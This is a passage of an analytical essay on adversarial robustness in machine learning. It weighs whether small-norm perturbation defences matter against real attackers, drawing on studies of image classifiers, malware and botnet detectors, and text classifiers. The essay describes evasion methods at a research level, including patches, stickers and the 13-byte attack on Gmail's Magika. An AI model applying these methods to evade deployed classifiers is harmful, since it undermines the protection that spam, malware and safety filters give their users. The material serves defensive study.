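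Keeping the budget small avoids forced errors but leaves a model's behaviour on more distant images unconstrained. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust ImageNet classifiers to favour different labels. Sixty people chose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50% because one of the two classifiers always matches the label a person picks. The result therefore shows only that none of the four agreed with people much more often than the others.

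Seventeen other robust classifiers are more informative because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All 17 came from an l-infinity benchmark, so models trained for l2 might behave differently. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the classifiers with higher robust accuracy agreed with people more often.

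## The objection that real attackers are not limited to small changes

Keeping the budget small avoids forced errors, but few real systems face an attacker limited to such small changes. Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection in 2018 against papers that defend models from small changes and justify the work by security. They did not apply it to research with other motives or to some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion.

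More than fifty papers followed what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, adds a change with an lp norm of at most ε, and wins if the model gives a wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who would follow these rules.

### Five kinds of attacker

They sort attackers by whether they choose the input they start from, and by what must be true of the input they submit:

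| Kind of attack | Starting input | Condition on the submitted input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content survives | A harasser posts an intimate picture of a particular person and has to get past a filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It seems genuine to people | A television advertisement makes a voice assistant place an order |
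| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain kind of content or payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The harasser needs the picture to show a particular person, so they have to work with the pictures they have of that person. A troll who wants to get any obscene picture onto a social network can keep trying different ones. Spammers often make an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a change from.

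Gilmer and colleagues admit that the voice-assistant example works only if someone whose suspicion matters is listening and the device does not confirm the order aloud. Their example of face recognition at a guarded site is stronger. A group of banned people wants to get any one member past the cameras, while guards watch for odd behaviour and covered faces. They can use any disguise that looks like a real face, however little it resembles the wearer's own.

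For the first row of the table, they looked for a product, service or system that someone would want to attack with a change that had to be undetectable. They found no compelling case. A subtle attack is often better for the attacker, who can deny it more easily and may be able to use it for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can make a visible one, or start from a different input.

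### Stop signs, malware and number plates

The attacker mentioned most often in defence papers subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against every model. Wind knocks signs down too, so self-driving cars have to be designed to handle missing signs anyway, as well as pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them.

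Subtlety could still help here, since a sticker may well stay up longer than a bag. But the sticker only has to look like ordinary graffiti, which is a much looser condition than keeping the perturbation's norm small. Carlini and colleagues doubt the example for a different reason in a footnote to the 2019 guidance. They say attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

Malware authors have real motives to attack, but they don't follow the standard rules either. Two defence papers assumed that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen malicious program and changes only a few of the features that the classifier reads. Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible, because malware authors write the program themselves and can rearrange its code in many ways. Sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it. A classifier that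 they can fool may still be worth running if it relies on features that are hard to change.

In several other proposed attacks, a person is likely to check the machine's answer:

- A driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs. A clear spray that overexposes the plate defeats the reviewer as well.
- A fraudster could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looks at the image will see the mismatch. Ordinary forgery might work better.
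- Someone could wear patterned glasses to pass for an authorised person at a checkpoint, but a good prosthetic disguise would also fool the guard.

Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, advises anyone protecting a machine-learning system to consider first "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things", and only later an expert manipulating the network.

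### Submitting an unaltered image

The simplest attack on a classifier requires no change to the image. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow's 2019 attacker, who finds one such mistake and then repeats it, uses a version of this attack. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed is vulnerable to it, because every one makes some errors on unaltered images.

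They cite eleven papers whose defences increased that error rate. Against this attack, a model with such a defence does worse than an undefended one. Robust accuracy does not reveal the problem, because in that test the attacker must use the images they are given and cannot choose an easier one.

The 2022 ImageNet classifier, for example, fails on more photographs when it is smoothed. Counting any abstentions as failures, it fails on 11.4% without smoothing, 17.2% when smoothed for an l2 budget of 0.5, and 40% when smoothed for a budget of 3.0. Someone submitting random photographs would therefore need about nine attempts on average to find a failure in the original classifier, six in the first smoothed version, and two or three in the second.

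People with no expertise fool image classifiers for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. One user dressed a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Others found everyday objects that the app got wrong, such as a granola bar or a traffic cone.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume that losing clean accuracy makes a system less secure. They add that being wrong over a larger volume of possible inputs should only make a classifier easier to attack.

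Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed in a subsection of his own. He thinks the volume of errors usually doesn't matter for security, which depends instead on whether an attacker can find the errors easily and repeat them, and whether other models share them. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single altered image for each original image and budget. A single point has no volume, yet an undefended model gets most of these altered images wrong, and an attacker can compute each one in one step.

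Which of these views fits a case depends largely on whether the attacker can choose the starting image. A troll or spammer can, so they can exploit any ordinary error the classifier makes. Someone streaming a particular boxing match cannot switch to another that the copyright detector misses. If the detector recognises the match, they have to alter the video, and it matters a great deal whether a small alteration is enough.

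A defender who has to trade one kind of accuracy for the other can work out how common attacks must be to justify the trade. Let $L$ be the clean accuracy that a defence loses and $G$ the accuracy under attack that it gains. If a share $p$ of inputs come from attackers, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Goodfellow made this comparison for two defences in his 2018 lecture. One of them, adversarial logit pairing, was worth using on ImageNet only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs, because it gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it lost. Either logit pairing or no defence did better than the other defence at every share of attacks.

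The same calculation applies to the smoothed classifier, assuming that an attacker can always fool the original classifier. At a budget of 0.5, smoothing loses 5.8 points of clean accuracy and guarantees 71.1% accuracy under attack, so it improves overall accuracy if at least 7.5% of inputs are attacks. At a budget of 3.0, it loses 28.6 points and guarantees 13.1%, which raises the threshold to 69%. The true thresholds may be lower, because certified accuracy is a lower bound. The threshold for logit pairing may instead be higher, because Goodfellow's figures came from one particular attack and a better one could reduce the gain.

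These sums treat all errors as equally serious, but they seldom are. Losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than letting one advertisement through. The sums also assume that every attacker stays within the budget. If the real attackers ignore it and the defence does nothing to stop them, $G$ is zero and no loss of clean accuracy is justified, however large the share of attacks. I think this is the strongest form of the objection, because it means small-norm defences can do harm as well as fail to help.

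The conflict between the two kinds of accuracy may not be inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues studied an artificial dataset on which any ordinary errors imply that small l2 changes can fool the model. Networks trained on it were already nearly as robust in l2 as their error rates allowed, so the only way to make them much more robust was to reduce their ordinary errors. An attacker could reliably find mistakes even when a network's error rate was below one in a hundred million. Gilmer and colleagues point out that nobody had shown such a tight link between ordinary errors and robustness for photographs.

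### Reasons to study small changes anyway

Goodfellow accepted most of the factual objection. One slide in his lecture is headed "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball", and on another he says that the small-norm problem is not a current, applied security problem. He called it the drosophila of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. The problem is clearly defined and extremely hard for defenders to solve, which makes it a good subject for basic research whether or not anyone attacks this way.

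He also listed benefits outside security. Training on adversarial examples had at one time improved accuracy on ordinary images, and a related method for learning from partly labelled data had come first in a thorough comparison of such methods.

Two of the three motives in the 2019 guidance, finding rare failures and comparing machines with people, don't require a realistic attacker. Gilmer and colleagues don't object to these motives, but would like researchers to explain them better. They suggest presenting small-norm defences as contributions to machine learning. The disagreement is therefore mostly about papers that study the convenient problem of small perturbations and then claim to have made a product safer.

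Mangal and colleagues defend the small-norm model on security grounds too. They reply that nobody can formally specify when two images look alike. This is somewhat persuasive, because Gilmer and colleagues face the same difficulty. Gilmer's group wants better measures of whether a change preserves an image's content, but concedes that some of the best available ones rely on deep networks, and researchers are trying to measure the robustness of those same networks.

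For now, they suggest listing families of changes that plainly preserve content, training a model on some of them and testing it on the rest. This gives some evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar changes, but no proof. In reply, Mangal and colleagues offer the extension of norm-based methods to rotations, which does give proofs, but only for transformations that someone has thought of and described mathematically. If an attacker invents a new kind of change, those proofs don't cover it, and it may also defeat the model that did well in the tests.

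Mangal and colleagues also argue that robust models can make whole systems safer. They cite work on machines that steer by camera, in which a more accurate vision model allowed stronger proofs of safety. Models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust. That correlation is weak evidence, since it could arise because some images are both easy to classify and hard to disturb. Mangal and colleagues say the practical impact of the research is unclear, as companies deploy vulnerable models and few use certified defences.

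### An attacker with too much control

The opposite complaint is that the standard rules give the attacker too much power by letting them set every pixel exactly. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker has direct access to a model's input. They add that in malware detection and language modelling, an attacker may struggle even to work out what the input features are.

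Network intrusion detection is a clear case. These systems look for attacks in statistics about network traffic, and the statistics depend on one another. For example, someone who sends more packets usually sends more bytes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives this as one reason gradient-based attacks are impractical against these systems. An outsider also can't see the model's gradients, and the systems are not built to answer an outsider's queries.

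*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system in which outsiders had access to the model and could also submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. In total, 34.6% described a system in which outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had access to the model.

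They also compared the number of queries that published black-box attacks need with the number that real systems allow:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 16% |

Grosse and colleagues compared eleven black-box attacks, and eight of them needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few systems set their query limit in that range. The eight attacks would still work where queries are unlimited, but where the limit is below 100, an attacker may do better with unaltered inputs. For example, a model with a 2% error rate has about a 64% chance of making at least one mistake on 50 random inputs.

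The survey relies on what respondents knew and chose to report, and most of their companies were in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. Attackers without access to a model can also use a substitute model.

### What attackers and practitioners do

At a 2022 research seminar, participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The best-known study of real attackers, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), grew out of that seminar. It argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

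In slides from 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues describe searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and finding no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

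This sample could easily miss the attacks that matter most here. A successful gradient-based attack might leave the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, so the page would not be among the uncertain cases. An incident database has a similar gap, because victims can only report attacks they notice. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, concluding "We cannot prove it (yet)".

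The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues about the effort and money that attacks require is more persuasive. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the time of skilled people, and that time may be the larger expense. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four main security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort.

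An attacker also has to get past defenses other than the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer learns little from each attempt.

Other reviews point the same way, though they are less independent than they look. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines attacks reported as real, mainly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. It discounts some because they would not have achieved what a real attacker wants, and others because academics carried them out without malice and it is unclear who else would. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection repeats an earlier claim by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete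 evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners worry most about attackers tampering with training data and stealing models, while most research on attacks concerns adversarial examples.

The best evidence against this objection comes from Gmail, which used a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) made Magika misidentify 90% of malicious files by changing 13 bytes in each, with Google's approval. They also showed that a file changed this way could get past the whole system.

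Gmail was running the same version of Magika that Google had published, so anyone could have mounted a white-box attack. Attacking Magika was also easier than hiding malware from the specialised scanner. No criminal is known to have done this, but the attacker's easiest option was the kind of small change that researchers study. Gilmer and colleagues had not found this in any of their cases.

Nothing obliges a malware author to change only 13 bytes. Nasr and colleagues say so themselves, and count the bytes to show how weak the model is and to compare defences. This seems a better use of a small budget than treating it as a rule that attackers will follow. (They count changed bytes and do not measure l2 distance, so the case gives no particular support to l2.)

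In their experiments, adversarial training against changes of 10 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model had trained on succeeded almost every time. Google deployed a different defence. A well-resourced attacker without access to the model had to change 50 bytes to defeat it 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make the model hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, rather than robust to every attack.

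### What the objection defeats

A system is not secure merely because its model withstands small l2 changes. A certificate at an l2 radius of 0.5 offers no protection against a cropped video, a fallen stop sign or an ordinary photograph that the model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who claims a security benefit to name at least one real system and describe what its attackers can do.

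If a model fails against small changes, it also fails against any stronger attacker who can make those changes. This inference survives the objection, and the objectors' own five classes of attacker help to show why. A change too small to see preserves a picture's content and arouses no suspicion, so an attacker in any of the five classes who uploads image files can make one, provided they could have used the original picture. Attackers who cannot set the model's input directly, as with stickers and malware, may be unable to make such changes. The complaint that small changes are too weak a test therefore doesn't affect the inference, but the complaint that they assume too much control over the input can undermine it.

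Even where the inference holds, attackers may use a different weakness from the one it identifies. Fixing the identified weakness does little good while an easier attack remains possible.

Gilmer and colleagues also argue from containment. They call defending against an amateur who tries simple, random changes "a necessary step" towards defending against an expert who has full access to the model and can make any change that the amateur can. They would start with the amateur, whose attacks are more common and easier to measure, and who can already fool a leading defence by drawing random lines across handwritten digits.

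Containment supports both starting points equally, so it gives a defender no reason to prefer one. Rotations, crops and clean accuracy seem the better place to start for a filter that faces thousands of bored users. A model like Magika, whose weights anyone could download, is worth testing against small changes before release.

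## Whether robustness to small changes carries over to other attacks

Starting with small changes could make sense even when it isn't logically necessary, if the work also helped against other attacks. In 2014 Goodfellow and his co-authors hoped it would, but by 2018 Gilmer and colleagues thought it had not. Later experiments gave more mixed results. Whether robustness to small changes helps depends on the norm, how large a change the model was trained to withstand, and which attack one wants to stop.

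### A robust digit classifier under other attacks

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness to small changes carries over to other attacks, using the best defence then available for MNIST digits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained this network on PGD attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that budget despite many attempts.

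Gilmer and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size and required only that the digit stay legible. Their first attack left the strokes and the pixels within two steps of them unchanged, and altered the rest of the image freely. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, so its training gave no protection against this attack. Their second attack drew a line at a random angle across the digit. It used no knowledge of the network and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

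A larger budget would not have solved this, because the altered digits are so far from the originals in every lp norm that a budget large enough to include them would also include digits of other classes.

The network had seemed to resist l2 changes as well. Madry and colleagues reported quite good accuracy under PGD at an l2 budget of 4.5, large enough that some of the altered digits might confuse a person. But Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network in the same way and found that most of its apparent l2 robustness was not real. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in an MNIST image are blank, and an l-infinity attacker cannot push them past the threshold. An l2 attacker can, by concentrating the change on a few pixels, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the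 threshold, so PGD cannot find which pixels to change. When Tramèr and Boneh included attacks that use only the model's answers and don't need the gradient, accuracy at an l2 budget of 2 was 11.3%, only slightly above the 8.5% of an undefended network.

### Training against several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks, first separately and then together. For the combined training, they attacked each image in all three norms and trained on whichever result was worst. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST digits:

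| Trained against | Unaltered | l-infinity 0.3 | l1 10 | l2 2 | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The fourth row matters most to the case for l2. Training on l2 changes helped a lot against l1 attacks but gave almost no protection against l-infinity attacks, even though the l2 budget of 2 was four times the 0.5 that researchers usually allow on photographs.

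The combined network reached only 52.4%. If training against one norm had not interfered with training against the others, it could have reached 71.8%, the lowest of the three scores that the specialised networks achieved on their own attacks. Part of the shortfall arose because the combined network learned the same thresholds, which left the l1 and l2 attacks used in training with no gradient to follow, so they produced weak training examples.

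Tramèr and Boneh also prove that for some data a trade-off is unavoidable. Their data have two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and two kinds of clue. One strong clue, $x_0$, equals $y$ with a fixed probability. The other $d$ clues are weak, and each comes from a bell curve centred slightly to the correct side of zero:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

Suppose the strong clue is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak clues with η = 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate. One that adds up the weak clues is 99.9% accurate, because their total averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100.

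An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak clue by twice its average, which changes their total from 300 to −300 and makes the second classifier almost always wrong. The same budget is too small to flip the strong clue. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong clue by using the whole budget on it, but can move the total of the weak clues by only 2. Each classifier therefore withstands one attacker and fails against the other. By the theorem, every classifier has an average error rate of at least 50% against these two attackers, so none does better than a classifier that ignores the input.

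The bound also applies to an l2 attacker with a budget of 2, because that attacker can make every change the l1 attacker can. In this example, a classifier that adds up the weak clues keeps 84% accuracy against that l2 attacker. So one classifier can be robust in l2 and another in l-infinity, but no single classifier can be robust in both. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are much more complicated than this.

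Results on photographs are less stark. On CIFAR-10, their network trained on l1 changes kept 53.4% accuracy against l-infinity changes of size 4/255, where an undefended network scored 0%. Training on l-infinity changes helped less against the l1 attack, where accuracy was 16.4%. Training on both reached 61.1% against the worse of the two attacks, compared with the 66.2% possible without a trade-off.

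Training on small l-infinity changes did little to protect against rotations and shifts. When attacks could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 8.9% accuracy, compared with 5.9% for an undefended network. Training directly on rotated and shifted images raised accuracy against these attacks to 82.5%, but the resulting network had 0% accuracy against l-infinity changes.

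A network trained on both l-infinity changes and rotations with shifts did reasonably well against either attack alone, keeping 65.7% accuracy against whichever was worse for each image. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh combined smaller versions of the two. Defending against each type of attack separately may therefore not be enough, because an attacker can combine them.

### Attacks held back from training

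Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. They trained and tested the networks against five kinds of attack: perturbations bounded in each of the three norms, elastic warping of the image, and changes to the frequency values that JPEG compression stores. They used several sizes of each attack, since a network can seem to resist a new attack only because the attack is too small.

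Compared with l-infinity training, l2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against l-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. This is a reason to prefer l2 regardless of what researchers can prove. Training against strong warping lowered accuracy against every other kind of attack.

The same researchers then built a benchmark of attacks that defenders are supposed to leave out of training (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*). Besides l1 changes, warping and the JPEG attack, it includes artificial fog, snow and a textured noise, all adjusted to fool the network. Light snowflakes placed by an attacker caused more errors than heavy random snow.

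For each attack $A$, they compare the network's accuracy at six sizes of change with the best accuracy that training directly on that attack achieves:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under the attack and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the accuracy from direct training. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six attacks, and the budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1:

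| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 14.0 |
| l2, budget 0.59 | 86.6% | 27.1 |
| l2, budget 2.4 | 84.7% | 40.0 |
| l2, budget 9.4 | 76.8% | 50.7 |
| l2, budget 18.8 | 68.3% | 50.5 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 31.8 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, because even the best l2 training achieved only about half of what direct training would have. But the second row is probably the best evidence for starting with small perturbations. Training at an l2 budget of 0.59, close to the usual 0.5, nearly doubled the score and lowered clean accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

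Some of that gain comes from attacks that resemble the perturbations used in training. The l1 attack is norm-bounded, and the JPEG attack puts an l-infinity limit on the frequency values. The attacks were also targeted, which makes them harder to carry out. The improvement is still real, because ordinary training scored 14.0 under the same conditions.

The l-infinity results are less encouraging. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the network's score against l-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered its score on unforeseen attacks. Choosing between the networks by l-infinity score alone would therefore have favored the one that did worse on unforeseen attacks. With l2 training, the unforeseen score kept rising up to a budget of 9.4, about three times the largest radius at which smoothing certifies a useful share of ImageNet.

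### Stickers and patterned glasses

Researchers can test the hope more directly by training a classifier on small changes and then running a realistic attack on it, as Wu and colleagues did with stickers on stop signs. Their best classifier trained on l-infinity changes was 42.5% accurate, less than half as accurate as the one they trained on images partly covered by adversarial rectangles (occlusion).

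In the tests on faces, the attacker added patterned glasses that covered 6.5% of the picture. Accuracy was below 40% with the best l-infinity training against strong versions of the attack, and below 20% with smoothing even against fairly weak ones. The same classifiers did far better against norm-bounded attacks, so Wu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the mismatch between the two kinds of attack rather than to a failure of the training itself.

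They also tested a patch that an attacker can put on any picture, and ran the small-change test on the classifiers they had trained against occlusion. Together, these results show whether each kind of training helps against the other kind of attack:

| Trained against | Faces, patch on 10% of image | Faces, l-infinity 8/255 | Signs, patch on 10% of image | Signs, l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
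| Nothing | 41% | 0% | 59% | 25% |
| l-infinity changes | 34% | 74% | 70% | 87% |
| Occlusion | 98% | 0% | 89% | 47% |

On traffic signs, each kind of training helped against the other kind of attack, but on faces neither did. L-infinity training reduced accuracy from 81% to 48% when the patch covered 5% of a face.

The occlusion-trained face recogniser is a counterexample to the guidance's "almost certainly" claim. It withstands a fairly realistic attack but fails the small-change test completely at 8/255 and gets only about 1% right at 4/255. A defender worried only about patches could have skipped the small-change step without loss.

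The counterexample has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues pasted the patches onto digital images and did not photograph real ones. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) points out that their test used one patch design for many images, while patches made for a particular image are stronger. A stronger patch attack could lower the 98% figure considerably, but it seems unlikely to lower it to the level of the undefended network, because the same training also held up against the patterned glasses.

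### Botnets, malware and text

Realistic attacks are often slow to run, which is a practical reason to hope that training on faster, unrealistic ones is enough. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compared the speed of the two kinds of attack on Windows malware classifiers. A realistic attack that rewrites a working program took 45 seconds per example, more than 22,000 times as long as the 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic attack that runs PGD on the program's features.

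They tested this kind of substitution in three fields, with three different results.

The first was the detection of botnets, networks of hijacked computers, from traffic statistics. They trained detectors with PGD at an l2 budget of 12. None of the examples PGD produced obeyed the rules that link the statistics of real traffic. They then tested the detectors against FENCE, an attack that does obey those rules. Accuracy on attacked botnet traffic rose from 0%, 71% and 85% on the three datasets to 100% on all three.

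This is the clearest success for l2 training. It came largely because FENCE had the same l2 budget as PGD and could make only some of the changes that PGD could. The 100% may also overstate the detectors' robustness. Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only botnet traffic and measured ordinary performance with a statistic that does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector that had become much more likely to raise alarms could get the same scores.

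Training text classifiers on misspelled words partly protected them against attacks that replace words with synonyms. For a classifier of offensive tweets, it raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 19%, while training on synonyms raised it to 43%. Training on four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap. Training on one synonym attack, however, protected the classifiers about as well against a second synonym attack.

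For malware classifiers, training on examples that take little compute to generate gave little or no protection. But Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liang Tong and others in which norm-based training did work, so the evidence on malware is mixed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences between their experiments to the direction and distance that each attack moved the inputs. In the botnet and text experiments, the unrealistic and realistic attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction. In the malware experiment, the directions differed, and the unrealistic attack moved inputs much less far. This explanation is sensible, but a defender can check the directions only after building the realistic attack, and by then has less need for the unrealistic one as a substitute.

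### Methods that carry over

The techniques developed for small changes have carried over to other attacks better than the robustness itself. Tramèr and Boneh used adversarial training, the standard defence against small changes, to get 82.5% accuracy against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues also used it, with an attack that tries a grey rectangle in many positions, keeps the position that hurts the classifier most, and then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle. They had to redefine which changes were allowed, but they kept the training method and most of the existing attack.

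Proof methods have also carried over. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* extended interval bound propagation, which researchers had developed for norm-bounded changes, to produce the first certificates against patches. It also found that robustness to one shape of patch transferred well to other shapes. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on rectangular occlusions, the robustness carried over to triangles, circles and a heart.

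Designers of a new defence can therefore borrow a method and apply it directly to the attack they care about.

### The small-change test in 2026

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its models on four tests with ordinary models. The best results were:

| Images, norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
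|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All four results come from MeanSparse, a method that Sajjad Amini and colleagues published in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead lists the CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on the leaderboard, with 73.71%. None of the four tests covers l2 changes on ImageNet.

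These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. At an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the figure is 87.28%, compared with a certified accuracy of 65.5% for the 2022 smoothing method.

The usual l2 test on small photographs is therefore fairly close to solved in practice, though not with provable guarantees. The best l2 model is also 0.17 points more accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network of similar design. However, Bunzel found that the l2 models lost an average of 3.5 points of this accuracy, compared with 7.6 for the l-infinity models on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 for those on ImageNet.

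The comparison looks worse against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, which is 99.5% accurate. The best l2 model makes about nine times as many mistakes on unaltered images, so an attacker who submits such images would find a mistake about nine times as fast.

Progress on the l-infinity test has slowed. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% robust accuracy for a leading CIFAR-10 model from 2023, and the best model of 2024 scored less than five points higher. Bunzel reported in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no model newer than 2024.

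### Two readings of slow progress

One reading of the slow progress on small changes is that the problem is basic and hard. In the l-infinity test, the attacker is known and has a fixed budget, and the images are familiar photographs, yet the best model still gets almost a quarter of CIFAR-10 images wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score only about 90%, so some of those errors don't reflect a weakness in the models. But by the containment argument, defending against an attacker who may edit a picture freely must be at least about as hard. For a copyright filter, slow progress on small changes is a good reason to expect even slower progress on the real problem, but it doesn't suggest that researchers could have gone faster.

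The other reading is that researchers misdirected their effort. Wu and colleagues reached 90.5% on attacked stop signs in a single paper, and Tramèr and Boneh reached 82.5% against rotations and shifts. Both used a training method that took years of refinement to reach 75% against l-infinity changes. Stickers and rotations are different problems from small changes, and they seem easier. Someone defending road signs who started with small changes would be working on a harder problem than their own, and solving it would only partly help.

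The correct interpretation depends on the attacker, as it did for the containment argument. Slow progress is not enough to show which interpretation is correct, because progress would be slow whether the problem was hard or badly chosen.

A better test is whether models that score higher on small changes also do better against attacks they were not trained against. In the 2019 experiments they did up to a point, after which more l-infinity training made them do worse. Those networks predate the current leading models, so they don't show whether the rise from 70.69% to 75.28% brought any protection against fog, warping or stickers. *Auto-ART* evaluates ten RobustBench models in l1, l2 and l-infinity, on the grounds that a score in one norm can hide failures in another, but all three tests still cap the norm of the change.

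## The argument applied to language and multimodal models

Testing robustness to small l2 perturbations suits images because a pixel value can change by a tiny amount. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly. Each token has a number, but the numbers are arbitrary labels, so the l2 distance between them is meaningless. Text therefore needs a different small, well-defined first test.

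### Why text has no small l2 ball

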